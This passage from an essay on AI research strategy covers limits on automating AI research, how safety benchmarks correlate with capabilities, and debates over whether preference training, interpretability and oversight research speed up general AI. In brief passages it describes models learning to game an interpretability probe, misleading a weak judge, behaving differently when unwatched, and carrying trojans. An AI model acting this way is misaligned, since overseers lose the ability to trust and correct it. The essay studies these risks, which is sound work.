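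A larger uncertainty is how much AI progress depends on open-ended research and how much comes from improving well-defined measures. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know. If most of it comes from improving such measures, agents with poor judgement could take the loop of AI improving AI quite far. METR's estimate doesn't help answer this, because it too concerns well-specified tasks.

### Can coding research be kept separate?

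Epoch AI divides AI development into more than sixty tasks, from deciding what to work on to running training and reporting the results, and rates how far AI automates each. By that list, coding agents automate AI research, and agents that launch and analyse experiments do so more directly. Chip design also belongs in this category because better chips allow more experiments.

Training tasks built from AI research probably deserve the most suspicion. For example, a developer could have a model train a small network and reward the model for lowering the loss. Several of the tests listed by Kirgis and colleagues have this form, and any test that a program can score can also be used for training. Tools that judge research raise the same concern because, as Kirgis and colleagues note, a reliable automatic judge could drive quick progress through reinforcement learning. In their test, the agents'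 own reviewer never accepted a draft, while one of the outside AI reviewers recommended accepting early drafts. Both of the agents' papers were bad, so the test doesn't show whether their own reviewer would have accepted a good one.

Ordinary coding research is much harder to separate from research that automates AI research. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* argues that much of AI research reduces to software engineering, and Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) concludes that progress in coding has already automated a major component of AI research. A model that is better at finding faults in a bank's payment system will usually also be better at finding faults in a training run.

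But projects differ in how much they advance AI research. A company that builds a payroll assistant on an existing model adds almost nothing, while one that trains a new model to manage large software projects adds a lot. The outside tests also suggest a distinction between engineering and research judgment. Agents can already do much of the engineering, so the dangerous step may be teaching them to recognise a weak experiment or abandon an unpromising approach. OpenAI's September figures fit this, since high-level planning made up only a tiny share of its agents' output. Unfortunately, medical researchers would want an assistant with those skills too.

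### Forethought's proposed restriction

Forethought would give an international project a monopoly on training runs that exceed a computation threshold and also aim to produce AI that can meaningfully automate machine-learning research, engineering or chip design, or create other potential catastrophes such as engineered pathogens. Companies could still do all other training runs, including large ones for, say, cancer screening.

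Governments could require permission for every run above the threshold and grant it to trusted companies that accept oversight and agree not to improve the automation of AI research. Or they could require no permission but make it illegal to produce a model with the forbidden ability. Forethought considers requiring permission more restrictive but less risky.

It predicts that either version would be enforceable because few companies can afford such runs. Inspectors could test a model at intervals during training, or work inside the company. Executives would risk prison if they cheated, and could still make large profits from other kinds of AI if they complied.

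A reader of the note asks how anyone could draw a bright line around AI that does AI research. Forethought answers, in effect, that the law doesn't need one, since financial fraud is illegal although no statute lists every form of it. The comparison works for a company that secretly trains an automated researcher, but less well for one that sells coding assistants, because the forbidden ability is close to the product. Current coding models already do so much machine-learning engineering that a ban on AI that can "meaningfully automate" AI research would cover most of the leading ones.

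The threshold is also hard to set. Kaplan writes that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used under 10²⁶ operations, so a limit at that level would miss them. A much lower limit could cover many more companies than the handful Forethought has in mind. Forethought also worries that third parties could turn a permitted model into a forbidden one with some extra training. It presents the note as work in progress that it doesn't plan to pursue.

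When a restriction applies only to some models, computation can shift to others. Last August, OpenAI required its Astra model to run in more secure research environments. Within a week, Astra-class models were receiving 59% less computation in the reinforcement learning that OpenAI tracked. About 85% of that reduction was offset by increases for other models, so the total hardly changed. Forethought wants computation to move to safer uses in this way, but the danger falls only if the models that receive it are worse at AI research.

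### Limits on the pace, and the use for safety

Some people doubt that better research agents will change the pace of AI much, because they think organisations and computation set it. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks, and thinks computation may matter more as other limits disappear. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Anthropic also describes a future in which shortages of energy and chips stall the trend, but considers it unlikely.

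METR's estimate is evidence against the strongest version of this view, since progress appears to have doubled despite these limits. It doesn't rule out a weaker version, such as Cotra's square-root model, in which ten times the labour makes research about 3.2 times as fast and a hundred times the labour makes it 10 times as fast. A tenfold speedup would be much slower than many forecasts of an intelligence explosion, but it would still fit ten years of algorithmic progress into one. Organisations can also adapt. Several OpenAI teams that held regular sessions to help researchers with faulty experiments saw attendance fall this year as agents took over the work, and one team stopped holding them.

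The other objection is that the same agents can do safety research. OpenAI gives this as one of its reasons for building an automated researcher, but it also says it can't assume that alignment will keep pace. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules on the same weekend the company published those plans.

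If automation made capabilities and safety research both ten times faster, researchers would finish as much safety work before general AI arrived as they would have without it, but legislators, courts and the public would have a tenth of the time to prepare. An equal speed-up is optimistic, because agents do best when a program can check their answers. A program can easily check whether training loss has fallen, but it is much harder to check whether a model will stay honest when nobody is watching. A company that divides its agents equally between the two kinds of research may therefore still speed up capabilities more.

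## How much does safety research advance capabilities?

A project meant to make models safer can also make them more capable, a side effect researchers call a capabilities externality. Dividing staff or AI agents between safety and capabilities therefore doesn't keep the two kinds of research separate. If the externality is large, a safety project may speed up the arrival of general AI more than it helps people prepare for it.

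### Measuring both effects

In 2022 Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside proposed that safety researchers measure how much their work advances capabilities. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) ask researchers to measure both how much a method improves its safety goal and how it changes scores that usually rise with general ability, such as accuracy at recognising images or points won in video games.

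The three count prediction, classification, reasoning, planning, research and decisions made over many steps as general abilities. They also include generating and compressing data, following clear instructions, and being helpful and informative. Their list extends to efficiency, scalability, better optimisation, learning without labelled examples, access to the internet, open-ended goals and recursive self-improvement. They exclude specialised uses such as climate modelling.

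The paper's main example is an image classifier that also has to detect anomalies, meaning pictures unlike anything in its training data. A system that notices an anomaly can ask a person to check it. Among ordinary classifiers, the more accurate ones also tend to detect anomalies better, but if that trend continued to perfect accuracy, the anomaly-detection score would still be only about 88%, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect.

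More accurate classifiers usually detect anomalies better, so a researcher who improves anomaly detection only by raising accuracy achieves what other people's capabilities research would have achieved anyway. The proposal is to credit safety research only for gains above this trend. Suppose each extra point of accuracy usually comes with half a point of anomaly detection. A method that adds four points of accuracy and five of anomaly detection gets credit for three, because the trend accounts for the other two. A method that adds three points of anomaly detection without changing accuracy gets the same credit without making the model more capable.

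Some safety goals have to be divided into parts before anyone can apply the test. Hendrycks and Mazeika divide truthfulness into accuracy, calibration and honesty. Suppose a chatbot wrongly believes that a bridge opened in 1932. If it gives that date, it is honest but inaccurate. If it says it is 95% sure, and only 60% of its answers at that confidence are right, it is also badly calibrated. Teaching it more history would correct the date, but that is ordinary capabilities research. Teaching it to express less confidence, or never to state what it believes to be false, needn't add to its knowledge.

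Hendrycks also judged how each main area of safety research affects capabilities. Many methods for calibration and anomaly detection leave the model unchanged, so they can't make it more capable. Research on trojans, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger sets off, is too specialised to help much with anything else. Training a model to avoid gaining power would probably make it less capable, which would give companies and armies a reason not to use the method.

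### Safetywashing

Those verdicts were mostly informed judgements. *Safetywashing* (2024), by Ren, Basart and colleagues including Hendrycks and Mazeika, measured whether common safety benchmarks test anything that capability benchmarks don't. If they don't, a company can train a bigger model and advertise its higher score as progress on safety, which is the practice the title refers to.

The team first gave each model a single score for general ability. It put results from 12 tests of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense on a common scale, then found the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most, known as the first principal component. This combination accounted for 71% of the variation among 26 chat models and 78% among 27 base models. The chat model scores listed in the paper range from −7.56, for a small version of Qwen-1.5, to 4.85, for Mixtral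 8x22B.

Next, the team ranked the models by ability and by their score on each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, 0% means they have no relationship, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. The team scored every benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model.

| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with general ability |
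|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages (used in research on oversight) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| ANLI | Handles language questions that fooled earlier models | 81.5% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives conversational answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions (used in research on oversight) | 77.7% |
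| Chatbot Arena | Wins users' votes against other chatbots | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats social groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids American stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Calibration error on MMLU | Matches its confidence to its accuracy | 20.1% |
| GCG | Resists harmful requests with computer-generated text attached | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves ethically in text adventure games | −49.9% |
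| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge relevant to biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the average correlation between ability benchmarks was 67.5%. Ren and colleagues call a correlation below 40% low. By their count, around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with general ability. Most of those also correlated with the amount of computation used in training, so a developer could improve its scores just by using more computation.

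The results support the division of truthfulness into parts. TruthfulQA, despite its name, mostly measures accuracy, while calibration error measures something else. But the choice of calibration measure matters a lot. The Brier score, a popular alternative, had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy. For a model that always expresses the same confidence, it works out as

*Brier score = (confidence − accuracy)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)*

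where lower is better. A model that is 70% sure of every answer and right 70% of the time scores 0 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. One that is 95% sure and right 95% of the time scores about 0.05. Both are perfectly calibrated, and the second does better only because it knows more.

Tests with similar purposes can also relate to general ability in opposite ways. ANLI and GCG both test robustness, but only ANLI scores rise with general ability. In image recognition, accuracy on naturally confusing photographs had a correlation of 97.9% with ordinary accuracy, while resistance to small, deliberate pixel changes had a correlation of −41.8%. Ren and colleagues conclude that verbal arguments are a poor guide to which safety problems are separate from capabilities, and that anyone who creates a safety benchmark should report its correlation with ability.

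Ren and colleagues also argue that if more capable models do better on a safety benchmark, the problem will probably shrink without help from safety researchers. Their summary, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, recommends focusing on problems that scale doesn't solve. This is good advice when the benchmark captures the whole problem, but it is much weaker for alignment, because a model that wins votes in Chatbot Arena could still pursue a bad aim when nobody is checking. Ren and colleagues themselves say that current alignment benchmarks don't meaningfully capture such cases.

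### What a comparison of models can't show

The 2022 test applies to a method, whose effect a developer can measure by comparing one model's ability and safety before and after using it. The correlations can't isolate the effect of any method, because they compare 26 finished models from different developers that differ in size, data, age and safety training. If newer models are more capable and also get more safety training, the two scores will rise together even if neither causes the other.

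A method can improve a benchmark that closely tracks ability across models without making the model more capable. The Brier score, for example, is misleading for comparing different models, but Ren and colleagues accept that it may isolate calibration when researchers compare calibration techniques on the same model. Conversely, a new training method might greatly reduce sycophancy, which tends to be worse in more capable models, and also make the model much better at reasoning. The benchmark's negative correlation with ability wouldn't reveal the improvement in reasoning.

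Ren and colleagues know about the first problem but don't trust researchers to hold the model fixed. They say that researchers in some fields agreed to use measures that controlled for ability, then drifted back to ones that didn't. They would rather have benchmarks that nobody can improve simply by training a bigger model.

The sample is also small. Even if the 26 models were independent, a measured correlation of 40% would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about zero to almost 70%. The uncertainty is probably greater, since several of the models come from the same families. The extremes in the table are much more reliable than the boundary between "low" and "high".

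All of these models predate reasoning models, and nobody seems to have repeated the analysis on the leading models of 2025 or 2026. Some of the correlations may well have changed, especially for behaviour such as sycophancy that developers can train against. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes a dashboard that ranks newer models by their abilities and, separately, by their average score on six tests of high-risk behaviour. Researchers could use such data for a new comparison, but the average would hide the differences between tests that made the 2024 results interesting.

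### Training from human preferences

The longest argument about externalities concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the main method of preference training. For its InstructGPT models of 2022, OpenAI had people write good answers and rank the model's answers. It trained a second model to predict the rankings, then rewarded the first for answers the second rated highly. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion, so the training did more to please users than a more than hundredfold increase in size.

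InstructGPT's training did much less for ordinary test scores. Some of them fell, and OpenAI had to mix pre-training back in to recover most of the loss. The result of the two-measurement test therefore depends on the definition of general ability. If it means scores on standard tasks, InstructGPT had almost no externality. But Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside count helpfulness and following clear instructions as general abilities, and by that standard the externality was enormous.

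Hendrycks and Mazeika object that users prefer smarter models, so training for users' preferences can end up training for intelligence. They would rather have models learn lasting human values, such as friendship and knowledge, than learn which summary a user likes better. The high correlations for MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena show that more capable models please people more, but not that training a model to please people makes it more capable. The InstructGPT results suggest that such training had little effect on basic knowledge and reasoning.

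Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method at OpenAI, defends it on other grounds in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). He argues that the simplest plausible way to align a model is to have people judge its actions, perhaps with help from AI, and train it to act in ways they judge well. More ambitious proposals, including debate, need the same techniques. When he began, most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so few of them were interested in what would go wrong once it worked. He thinks building the basic method made it possible to study its failures.

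He also doubts that the research sped up AI by much. He thinks training models to copy good examples works nearly as well as preference training, which companies would soon have adopted anyway. He guesses that his work on preference training and early language models between 2017 and 2020 sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period, and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days (0.3% of four years is about four days). Both figures are guesses, and he is judging his own work. He adds that he was probably among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, though not among the top ten.

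This defence, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, appeared two months after ChatGPT. In the comments, one critic argues that preference training was almost the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. The critic estimates that ChatGPT affected AI research as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have, partly because it started a race between Google and Microsoft. The critic also doesn't think anyone else would soon have done the same. About two and a half years passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and by the critic's account the only other capabilities-focused laboratory to build such a training system in that time was Anthropic, where many of the staff came from OpenAI.

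Christiano gives more credit to the free and simple chat interface, to training for conversation, and to improvements in the underlying model that the public hadn't noticed. A comparison of two earlier OpenAI models offers some evidence. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 on answers that people had rated highly, and added reinforcement learning for text-davinci-003. Christiano reports that text-davinci-003 was only modestly better, and even that difference may be due to different training data.

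The critic's best evidence for the other side is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved erratically when it appeared in early 2023. Relying on another commenter's guess about how Microsoft trained it, the critic thinks the company used the next best method after preference training and got a chatbot too unreliable to sell. If so, preference training made the difference between a viable product and a failed one.

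When Christiano and the critic compared numbers, their views were closer than they had sounded. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, which made the extra $10 billion 2–5% of the total. Christiano accepted that share and guessed that the money could bring general AI forward by one or two weeks. He guessed one to four weeks for the release of ChatGPT as a whole. The critic thought the extra money was three to five times as harmful as average AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards general AI. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks.

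Preference training accounts for only some of those weeks, since ChatGPT also depended on its interface and its base model. But the estimates cover only the effects people could see in early 2023, and they are too low if experience with preference training also helped developers apply reinforcement learning to checkable tasks sooner. It is even harder to say how many weeks of alignment research the method saved. Someone who expects debate and similar techniques to work can reasonably accept losing a few weeks, but someone who thinks the whole approach will fail with very capable systems will see little benefit to justify the loss. Christiano agrees that this would be a powerful objection if it were true.

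Some critics also worry that preference training hides problems by teaching models not to do things that look bad. Christiano replies that researchers can still train models without it, and that preference training makes realistic failures easier to produce. For example, a researcher can use a weak judge on purpose, let the model learn to mislead it, and have a stronger judge check the results. But he doesn't count every improvement to the method as alignment research. He wants a specific argument that the work addresses an important failure.

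### Interpretability

In 2022, Hendrycks judged that interpretability hadn't helped anyone improve a model and was having no effect on capabilities research. By the end of that year there was a partial exception. Interpretability researchers had found "induction heads", parts of a transformer that look for an earlier appearance of the current piece of text and copy whatever came next. The designers of H3, an alternative to the transformer, turned this behaviour into a small test. Earlier alternatives did badly on it, so they built a new component that could copy this way. H3 came close to transformers at predicting text, though it didn't replace them.

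Interpretability did contribute to a new network design here, but only modestly. It is hard to find public examples since then of interpretability making a leading model much more capable in general. That is only partly reassuring, because companies don't have to publish how they improve their models.

Interpretability's good record may also be due to its lack of success. Hendrycks wrote that interpretability researchers had missed goals they set themselves, including finding a function that another person had deliberately hidden in a model. Methods too weak to explain why a model lies are also too weak to explain why it fails at algebra. If interpretability starts to work, developers could use it to find and correct both kinds of fault, so its past effect on capabilities is a poor guide to its future effect. The broader study of how models work already includes research that helps capabilities,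 such as predicting how ability grows with the size of a training run.

Developers could also use interpretability during training. For example, a probe could read a model's internal activity to estimate whether the model believes what it is saying, and a developer could reward the model whenever the probe gives a high rating. A comment on Christiano's post uses a similar example to explain the danger that the model may learn to produce the activity the probe rates highly, and so become harder to understand. Losing a safety tool this way could matter more than any gain in ability.

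### Robustness

Robustness research can make a model less capable. Developers train image classifiers to resist attack by showing them pictures altered slightly to fool them. When Hendrycks reviewed the field in 2022, this training dramatically reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures. Training language models on automatically generated attacks made little difference to their general ability. Training them on difficult examples written by people seemed to improve it, perhaps because answering those examples takes a better grasp of language.

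These are small externalities by the two-measurement test, but the test leaves out commercial effects. A delivery company won't buy a self-driving van that mistakes a dirty stop sign for an advertisement. Fixing that fault may make the van sellable without improving the system's other abilities, and the revenue can pay for larger models. Making chatbots more honest can have the same effect, because businesses hesitate to use one that confidently says false things.

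Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside accept that safer systems sell better and that this could speed up AI development, but they think the effect is very small compared with that of direct capabilities work. They add that an objection to anything that attracts money or attention to AI would apply even to public warnings about its dangers. Their reply is fair for most robustness research, but less convincing for research that fixes a single fault keeping a whole industry from using AI. The dispute over ChatGPT also shows how hard it is to estimate commercial effects, even after the fact.

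### AI-assisted oversight

People can't reliably judge answers to questions that are too hard for them. Research on using AI to help them judge is often called scalable oversight. Its methods include debate and amplification. In amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, has copies of a model answer them, and combines the results. Developers then train a new model to produce the combined answer directly, and the person uses the new model as an assistant for harder questions.

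Amplification is meant to make models more capable. Each new model has to be better at the task than the old one, or the next round has nothing to build on. Ren and colleagues discuss an argument that this whole field is late-stage capabilities work, because once models know more than the people who label their training data, developers will need better feedback to keep improving them, whether or not they care about safety.

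Ren and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, though they dismiss most verbal arguments on both sides. The two benchmarks they tested from oversight research, GPQA and QuALITY, are in effect tests of ability. They say that many oversight methods repackage ways of getting better answers to test questions, and that people increasingly use "oversight" to mean feedback on a model's intermediate steps, which makes the model better at mathematics.

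The correlations don't quite establish that, because researchers can use GPQA to study a judge instead of a model. Suppose a model gets 75% of the questions right, while a judge without expert knowledge gets 40% right alone and 60% after listening to two copies of the model debate. A better form of debate might raise the judge's score to 70% without changing the model. That improvement matters for oversight, but Ren and colleagues correlate the model's own score with ability.

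How much this research advances capabilities depends on how the judge is used. If a company uses it to decide whether a finished model's plan is safe to carry out, the model doesn't change. If the company uses the judge's decisions as rewards in training, the model will probably learn to answer harder questions. The projects that excite Christiano most include research of this second kind, which trains models to give more correct answers where people can't easily check them. He has a reason to call this alignment, since people will also be unable to check whether a very capable system's plans are harmful. But it would help any developer whose models give answers that its human judges can no longer assess reliably, so its effect on capabilities could be much larger than the effect interpretability or robustness research has had so far.

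### Should safety researchers avoid externalities altogether?

Hendrycks and Mazeika want researchers at least to improve safety relative to general capabilities. They also suggest a more cautious policy of advancing capabilities as little as possible. They argue that many important and neglected safety problems don't require new capabilities, and that researchers who do need more capable models can wait for the rest of the field to build them.

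*Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI* (2026) offers some support for this. An AI model classified 477 safety papers and posts from 2019 to 2025. It labeled 64% as needing no leading model for their main result and only 2.7% as impossible without one. Stronger models helped with the rest but weren't essential. The most-cited work relied on capable models more often, with only 45% needing no leading model and 7.3% requiring one. The labels are rough, since the model agreed exactly with the author on only five of the ten papers the author checked by hand. The study also measures how much safety research depends on capabilities, not how much it advances them.

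The main objection to the cautious policy is that it would rule out some of the most useful safety work. Christiano warns that if the alignment community deliberately avoids anything that would make AI systems useful, and perhaps avoids engineering altogether, its members will have little experience putting ideas into practice. They would need that experience even if the methods that eventually work look nothing like preference training. He also thinks it unwise to slow AI development by leaving systems bad at doing what people want.

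The disagreement is easier to see as a calculation:

*net benefit = safety gain − X × capabilities gain*

where *X* is how much harm a unit of capabilities progress does, compared with the good that a unit of safety progress does. Suppose one project produces 10 units of safety and 1 of capabilities, and another produces 1 unit of safety and no capabilities. The second has the better ratio and no externality. But the first does more good whenever 10 − *X* is greater than 1, that is, for any *X* below 9. A researcher who judges projects only by their ratio, or who refuses any externality at all, would pick the second project even then.

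This makes the strict rule look wasteful, but nobody knows *X* or can measure these units precisely. The people who estimate them often want to do the project, and their employers often profit from the capabilities. A simple rule is harder to bend. It blocks little useful work in areas such as anomaly detection, where researchers can easily avoid advancing capabilities. It blocks far more in preference training and assisted oversight, where the feature that makes a method useful for alignment also tends to make the model more useful in general. In those areas, an honest estimate of both effects is a better guide than a ban, provided that someone outside the project team checks it.

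*Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a call for proposals from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), offered $20 million over two years in partnership with the philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. It excluded proposals whose safety gains would come mainly from better scores on standard performance measures, such as accuracy on common tasks. *$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research*, which announced the programme to safety researchers, said that research that would substantially advance capabilities as a side effect was explicitly out of scope.

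The rule excludes only work whose safety benefits come mainly from better performance, such as a proposal to make a medical classifier safer just by making it more accurate. It allows a new way to monitor the classifier that also halves the cost of training, however much that speeds up the field. Preference training might qualify too, since its safety benefits don't come mainly from higher test scores.

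The same call excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, although Hendrycks considers externalities in that area quite easy to avoid. Applicants had to explain how they would establish and validate their safety claims, but the call didn't require them to measure the effect on general ability, a measurement that makes up half of the 2022 test. NSF later announced $10.9 million in awards under the programme. The last deadline for proposals passed in January 2024.

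## Which capabilities work is unlikely to speed up general AI?

Many people who improve AI for a living hardly advance general capabilities, though safety researchers often can't avoid doing so. Expert 6 in the 80,000 Hours survey thinks most people who apply machine learning to a practical problem, work on its theory or do a student project hardly advance general capabilities.

### Applications, theory and student projects

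Applying AI to one scientific problem usually produces a model that can do nothing else. Since February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run such a model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System, alongside its older physics-based one. The AI model uses current and six-hour-old temperatures, winds and other measurements for points all over the globe to predict the same quantities six hours ahead. It then uses that prediction as the new starting point and repeats the step until the forecast covers about two weeks.

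Much of the work behind the forecasting system is specific to weather. Its designers had to spread a grid over a sphere and decide how to weigh errors in surface temperature against errors in wind ten kilometres up. Neither decision helps anyone build a language model, and training on decades of weather records won't teach a model to write software. The system does contain a form of transformer, but meteorologists borrowed that from language modelling. Methods probably move from general to narrow AI more often than the reverse, because companies spend much more on general models.

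Theory is usually low-risk because it explains methods that developers already have. For example, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves why two simple formulas can predict how much a model gains from extra reinforcement learning. Other researchers were already using both formulas, and the proof assumes a much simpler model than any real one. Theory about how to run large training jobs is an exception, since a result like the Chinchilla rule makes large models cheaper to train.

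Expert 6 tells students to pick whichever project will teach them the most, because few people ever use the results of student projects. This advice fits a thesis better than an internship at a leading laboratory. Aidan Gomez was a University of Toronto student interning at Google when he and seven others invented the transformer.

### Two failures of prediction

The transformer began as an application, built by Google researchers who wanted a better way to translate text. In older networks such as LSTMs, each step of reading a sentence depended on the one before, so extra chips couldn't speed it up. The transformer removed that limit. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, trained it on 4.5 million pairs of English and German sentences. It scored 28.4 on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches human ones, while the best earlier system scored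 26.4 and took more than three times as much computation to train. Training took three and a half days on one machine with eight chips.

Judged by its purpose, "Attention Is All You Need" (2017) was translation research, but it contained hints of wider use. Vaswani and colleagues also tried the design on a grammar task, where it did well with little adjustment, and they planned to extend it to images, audio and video. NIPS, the conference that accepted the paper, published three reviews of it. None mentioned general AI, though two noted that training was faster, and one called the paper "the talk of the community" and expected it to change language processing almost immediately.

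The reviewers were right about efficiency but could hardly have known how much it would matter. The transformer's advantage is greatest in large training runs, and Gundlach and colleagues note that several other studies found that network design makes little difference to how quickly models improve with scale. Expert 6's question about training efficiency would have come closer to flagging the transformer than a question about its application. But it is about large models that understand the world, which hardly anyone was building in 2017.

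In 2022 researchers found that language models solved far more arithmetic problems, without any extra training, if the prompt included worked examples or just the sentence "Let's think step by step". This showed that models had an ability they weren't using and that developers could train them to use, although it looked like a tip for users. Cheng and colleagues trace a line of research from this kind of prompting, through methods that reward a model when a program confirms its answer, to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025.

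That order of events doesn't prove that prompting caused the later developments. A developer who rewarded correct answers might have noticed anyway that models do better when they write out their working. The case is still a warning about projects that seem safe because they leave the model unchanged, since other people may learn what to train next from a discovery about what an existing model can do.

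Both examples are famous because they turned out to matter, and nobody keeps a list of the translation systems and prompting tricks that had no wider effect. If one in every 10,000 harmless-looking projects brings general AI forward by a year and the rest have no effect, the average project brings it forward by about 53 minutes. That is too little to justify vetting every thesis, but the rare large effect is a good reason to look again at the few projects that improve a method other people could use for something else.

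### How well can researchers predict results?

Researchers find it hard to predict even the immediate results of a project. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked 25 natural language processing researchers which of two competing ideas from recent papers had done better on a set of tests. Five researchers judged each of 45 pairs, and the majority chose correctly for 22, no better than chance. Even the best researcher on each topic, chosen after the fact, was right only 60% of the time.

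With so few pairs, the experts may still be somewhat better than chance. But their question was easier than guessing whether a translation model will change the whole field in five years, because they knew the goal and the tests and only had to choose between two ideas.

AI may eventually do this better. Wen and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it access to older papers. It got 29 of the 45 right, and 77% of a larger set of 1,585. Without that training, leading models of the time did no better than chance. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) tested six leading models on a broader set of questions, including whether a scientific advance would happen, by what route and when. Their accuracy was limited, and their errors followed regular patterns. Neither test covered how much a result would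 speed up the rest of AI research, which someone judging acceleration risk needs to know.

### Does narrow training stay narrow?

A weather model can't learn chemistry, but training a language model on one subject might make it better at others. If so, a team that only wants a better puzzle solver could improve general reasoning by accident. Several groups have tested whether skills transfer this way in small open models, mostly using reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

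In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 7 billion parameters on fewer than 5,000 puzzles that involve working out who is a knight, who always tells the truth, and who is a knave, who always lies. Afterwards the model did better on two American school mathematics competitions that were not part of its training, by 125% on AIME and 38% on AMC. These are relative gains, so the first could mean few extra problems if the model solved very few to begin with. The model's answers also became four times as long, and it began to check its own work.

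Other experiments found smaller or mixed effects. In *LogicPuzzleRL* (2025), the same kind of puzzle raised the average score on seven mathematics tests by only 2.78%, while number puzzles such as Sudoku sometimes made a model worse at logic problems. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), Li, Pan and colleagues trained another model with 7 billion parameters on knights and knaves. Its score on the mathematics test MATH500 rose from 56.4% to 68.4%, but its average on two programming tests fell from 67.5% to 56.1%. Training on a number game instead cut the programming average to 29.6%, while training on two kinds of logic puzzle together raised it slightly, from 67.5% to 71.4%.

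Some of these changes have little to do with reasoning. A model can get the right answer and still be marked wrong because of how the answer is formatted. Li and colleagues found that one of the puzzle-trained models scored 73.2% on MATH500 with the prompt template used in training, but 1.8% with a different one. A gain or loss of a few points on an unrelated test is therefore weak evidence that a model's reasoning has improved or worsened.

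The effect of mathematics training on a model's other skills also depends on the training method. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of teaching mathematics to Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters. One version learned by copying worked solutions from a larger model, and the other by reinforcement learning on the final answers. On a programming test, the original model scored 29.7%, the copying version 21.9% and the reinforcement learning version 40.6%. On a test of following exact instructions, copying cut the score from 69.2% to 42.3%, while reinforcement learning left it almost unchanged. The paper reports a similar pattern across more than 20 existing models.

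Cheng and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning with the same starting model and mathematics problems from the same collection. They also added Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

| Test | Qwen3-14B, before and after | Gemma 3, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 14.3% → 33.1% | 25.9% → 28.4% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4% → 35.3% | 30.5% → 30.8% |
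| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3% → 66.1% | 69.3% → 65.0% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.4% → 47.3% | 38.1% → 35.9% |
| Using software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9% → 22.7% | 43.3% → 52.6% |
| Following exact instructions (IFEval) | 66.2% → 59.6% | 69.3% → 68.1% |

The same training made Qwen better at planning and science but worse at using tools, and had the opposite effects on Gemma. Qwen also lost almost seven points on following instructions, where Huan and colleagues had found a slight gain. The two studies differed in the details of their training, and apparently that is enough to reverse the direction of a small effect.

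Cheng and colleagues think the training mostly changes which strategies a model tends to use. They gave Qwen 240 questions and collected 16 answers to each, both before and after training. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About one in eight of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the original model's 16, though the original might have produced it with more tries. If they are right, training on mathematics helps with another task when the strategies it reinforces work there, and hurts when the task needs a strategy it has suppressed.

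The biggest general gains seem to come when narrow training brings out a useful habit, such as checking an answer, in a model that rarely did it before. Leading models already have that habit, so training them on more logic puzzles would probably help much less. This prediction extrapolates from models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and small experiments can mislead, as the transformer showed. Training on skills that no program can check, such as philosophical reasoning, may also generalize differently.

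### Narrow but hazardous

A project can be dangerous without bringing general AI any closer. The main example is a model that helps people design biological agents. Even if it had no other use and other developers learned nothing from it, somebody could still use it to start an epidemic. Such a project might be among the most dangerous despite carrying almost no acceleration risk.

Expert 6 mentions misuse only briefly, and says people generally consider it a less severe threat to humanity's survival than misalignment. Even if that is right, a smaller catastrophe is reason enough to stop a project. Biological design tools can also help to make vaccines and medicines, so whether to stop work on one depends on what it can do and who can use it. Expertise in general AI is of limited help in judging this. A rule that restricts only general abilities would not cover such a tool, which is why Forethought's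 proposed restriction also names engineered pathogens.

### Signs of low acceleration risk

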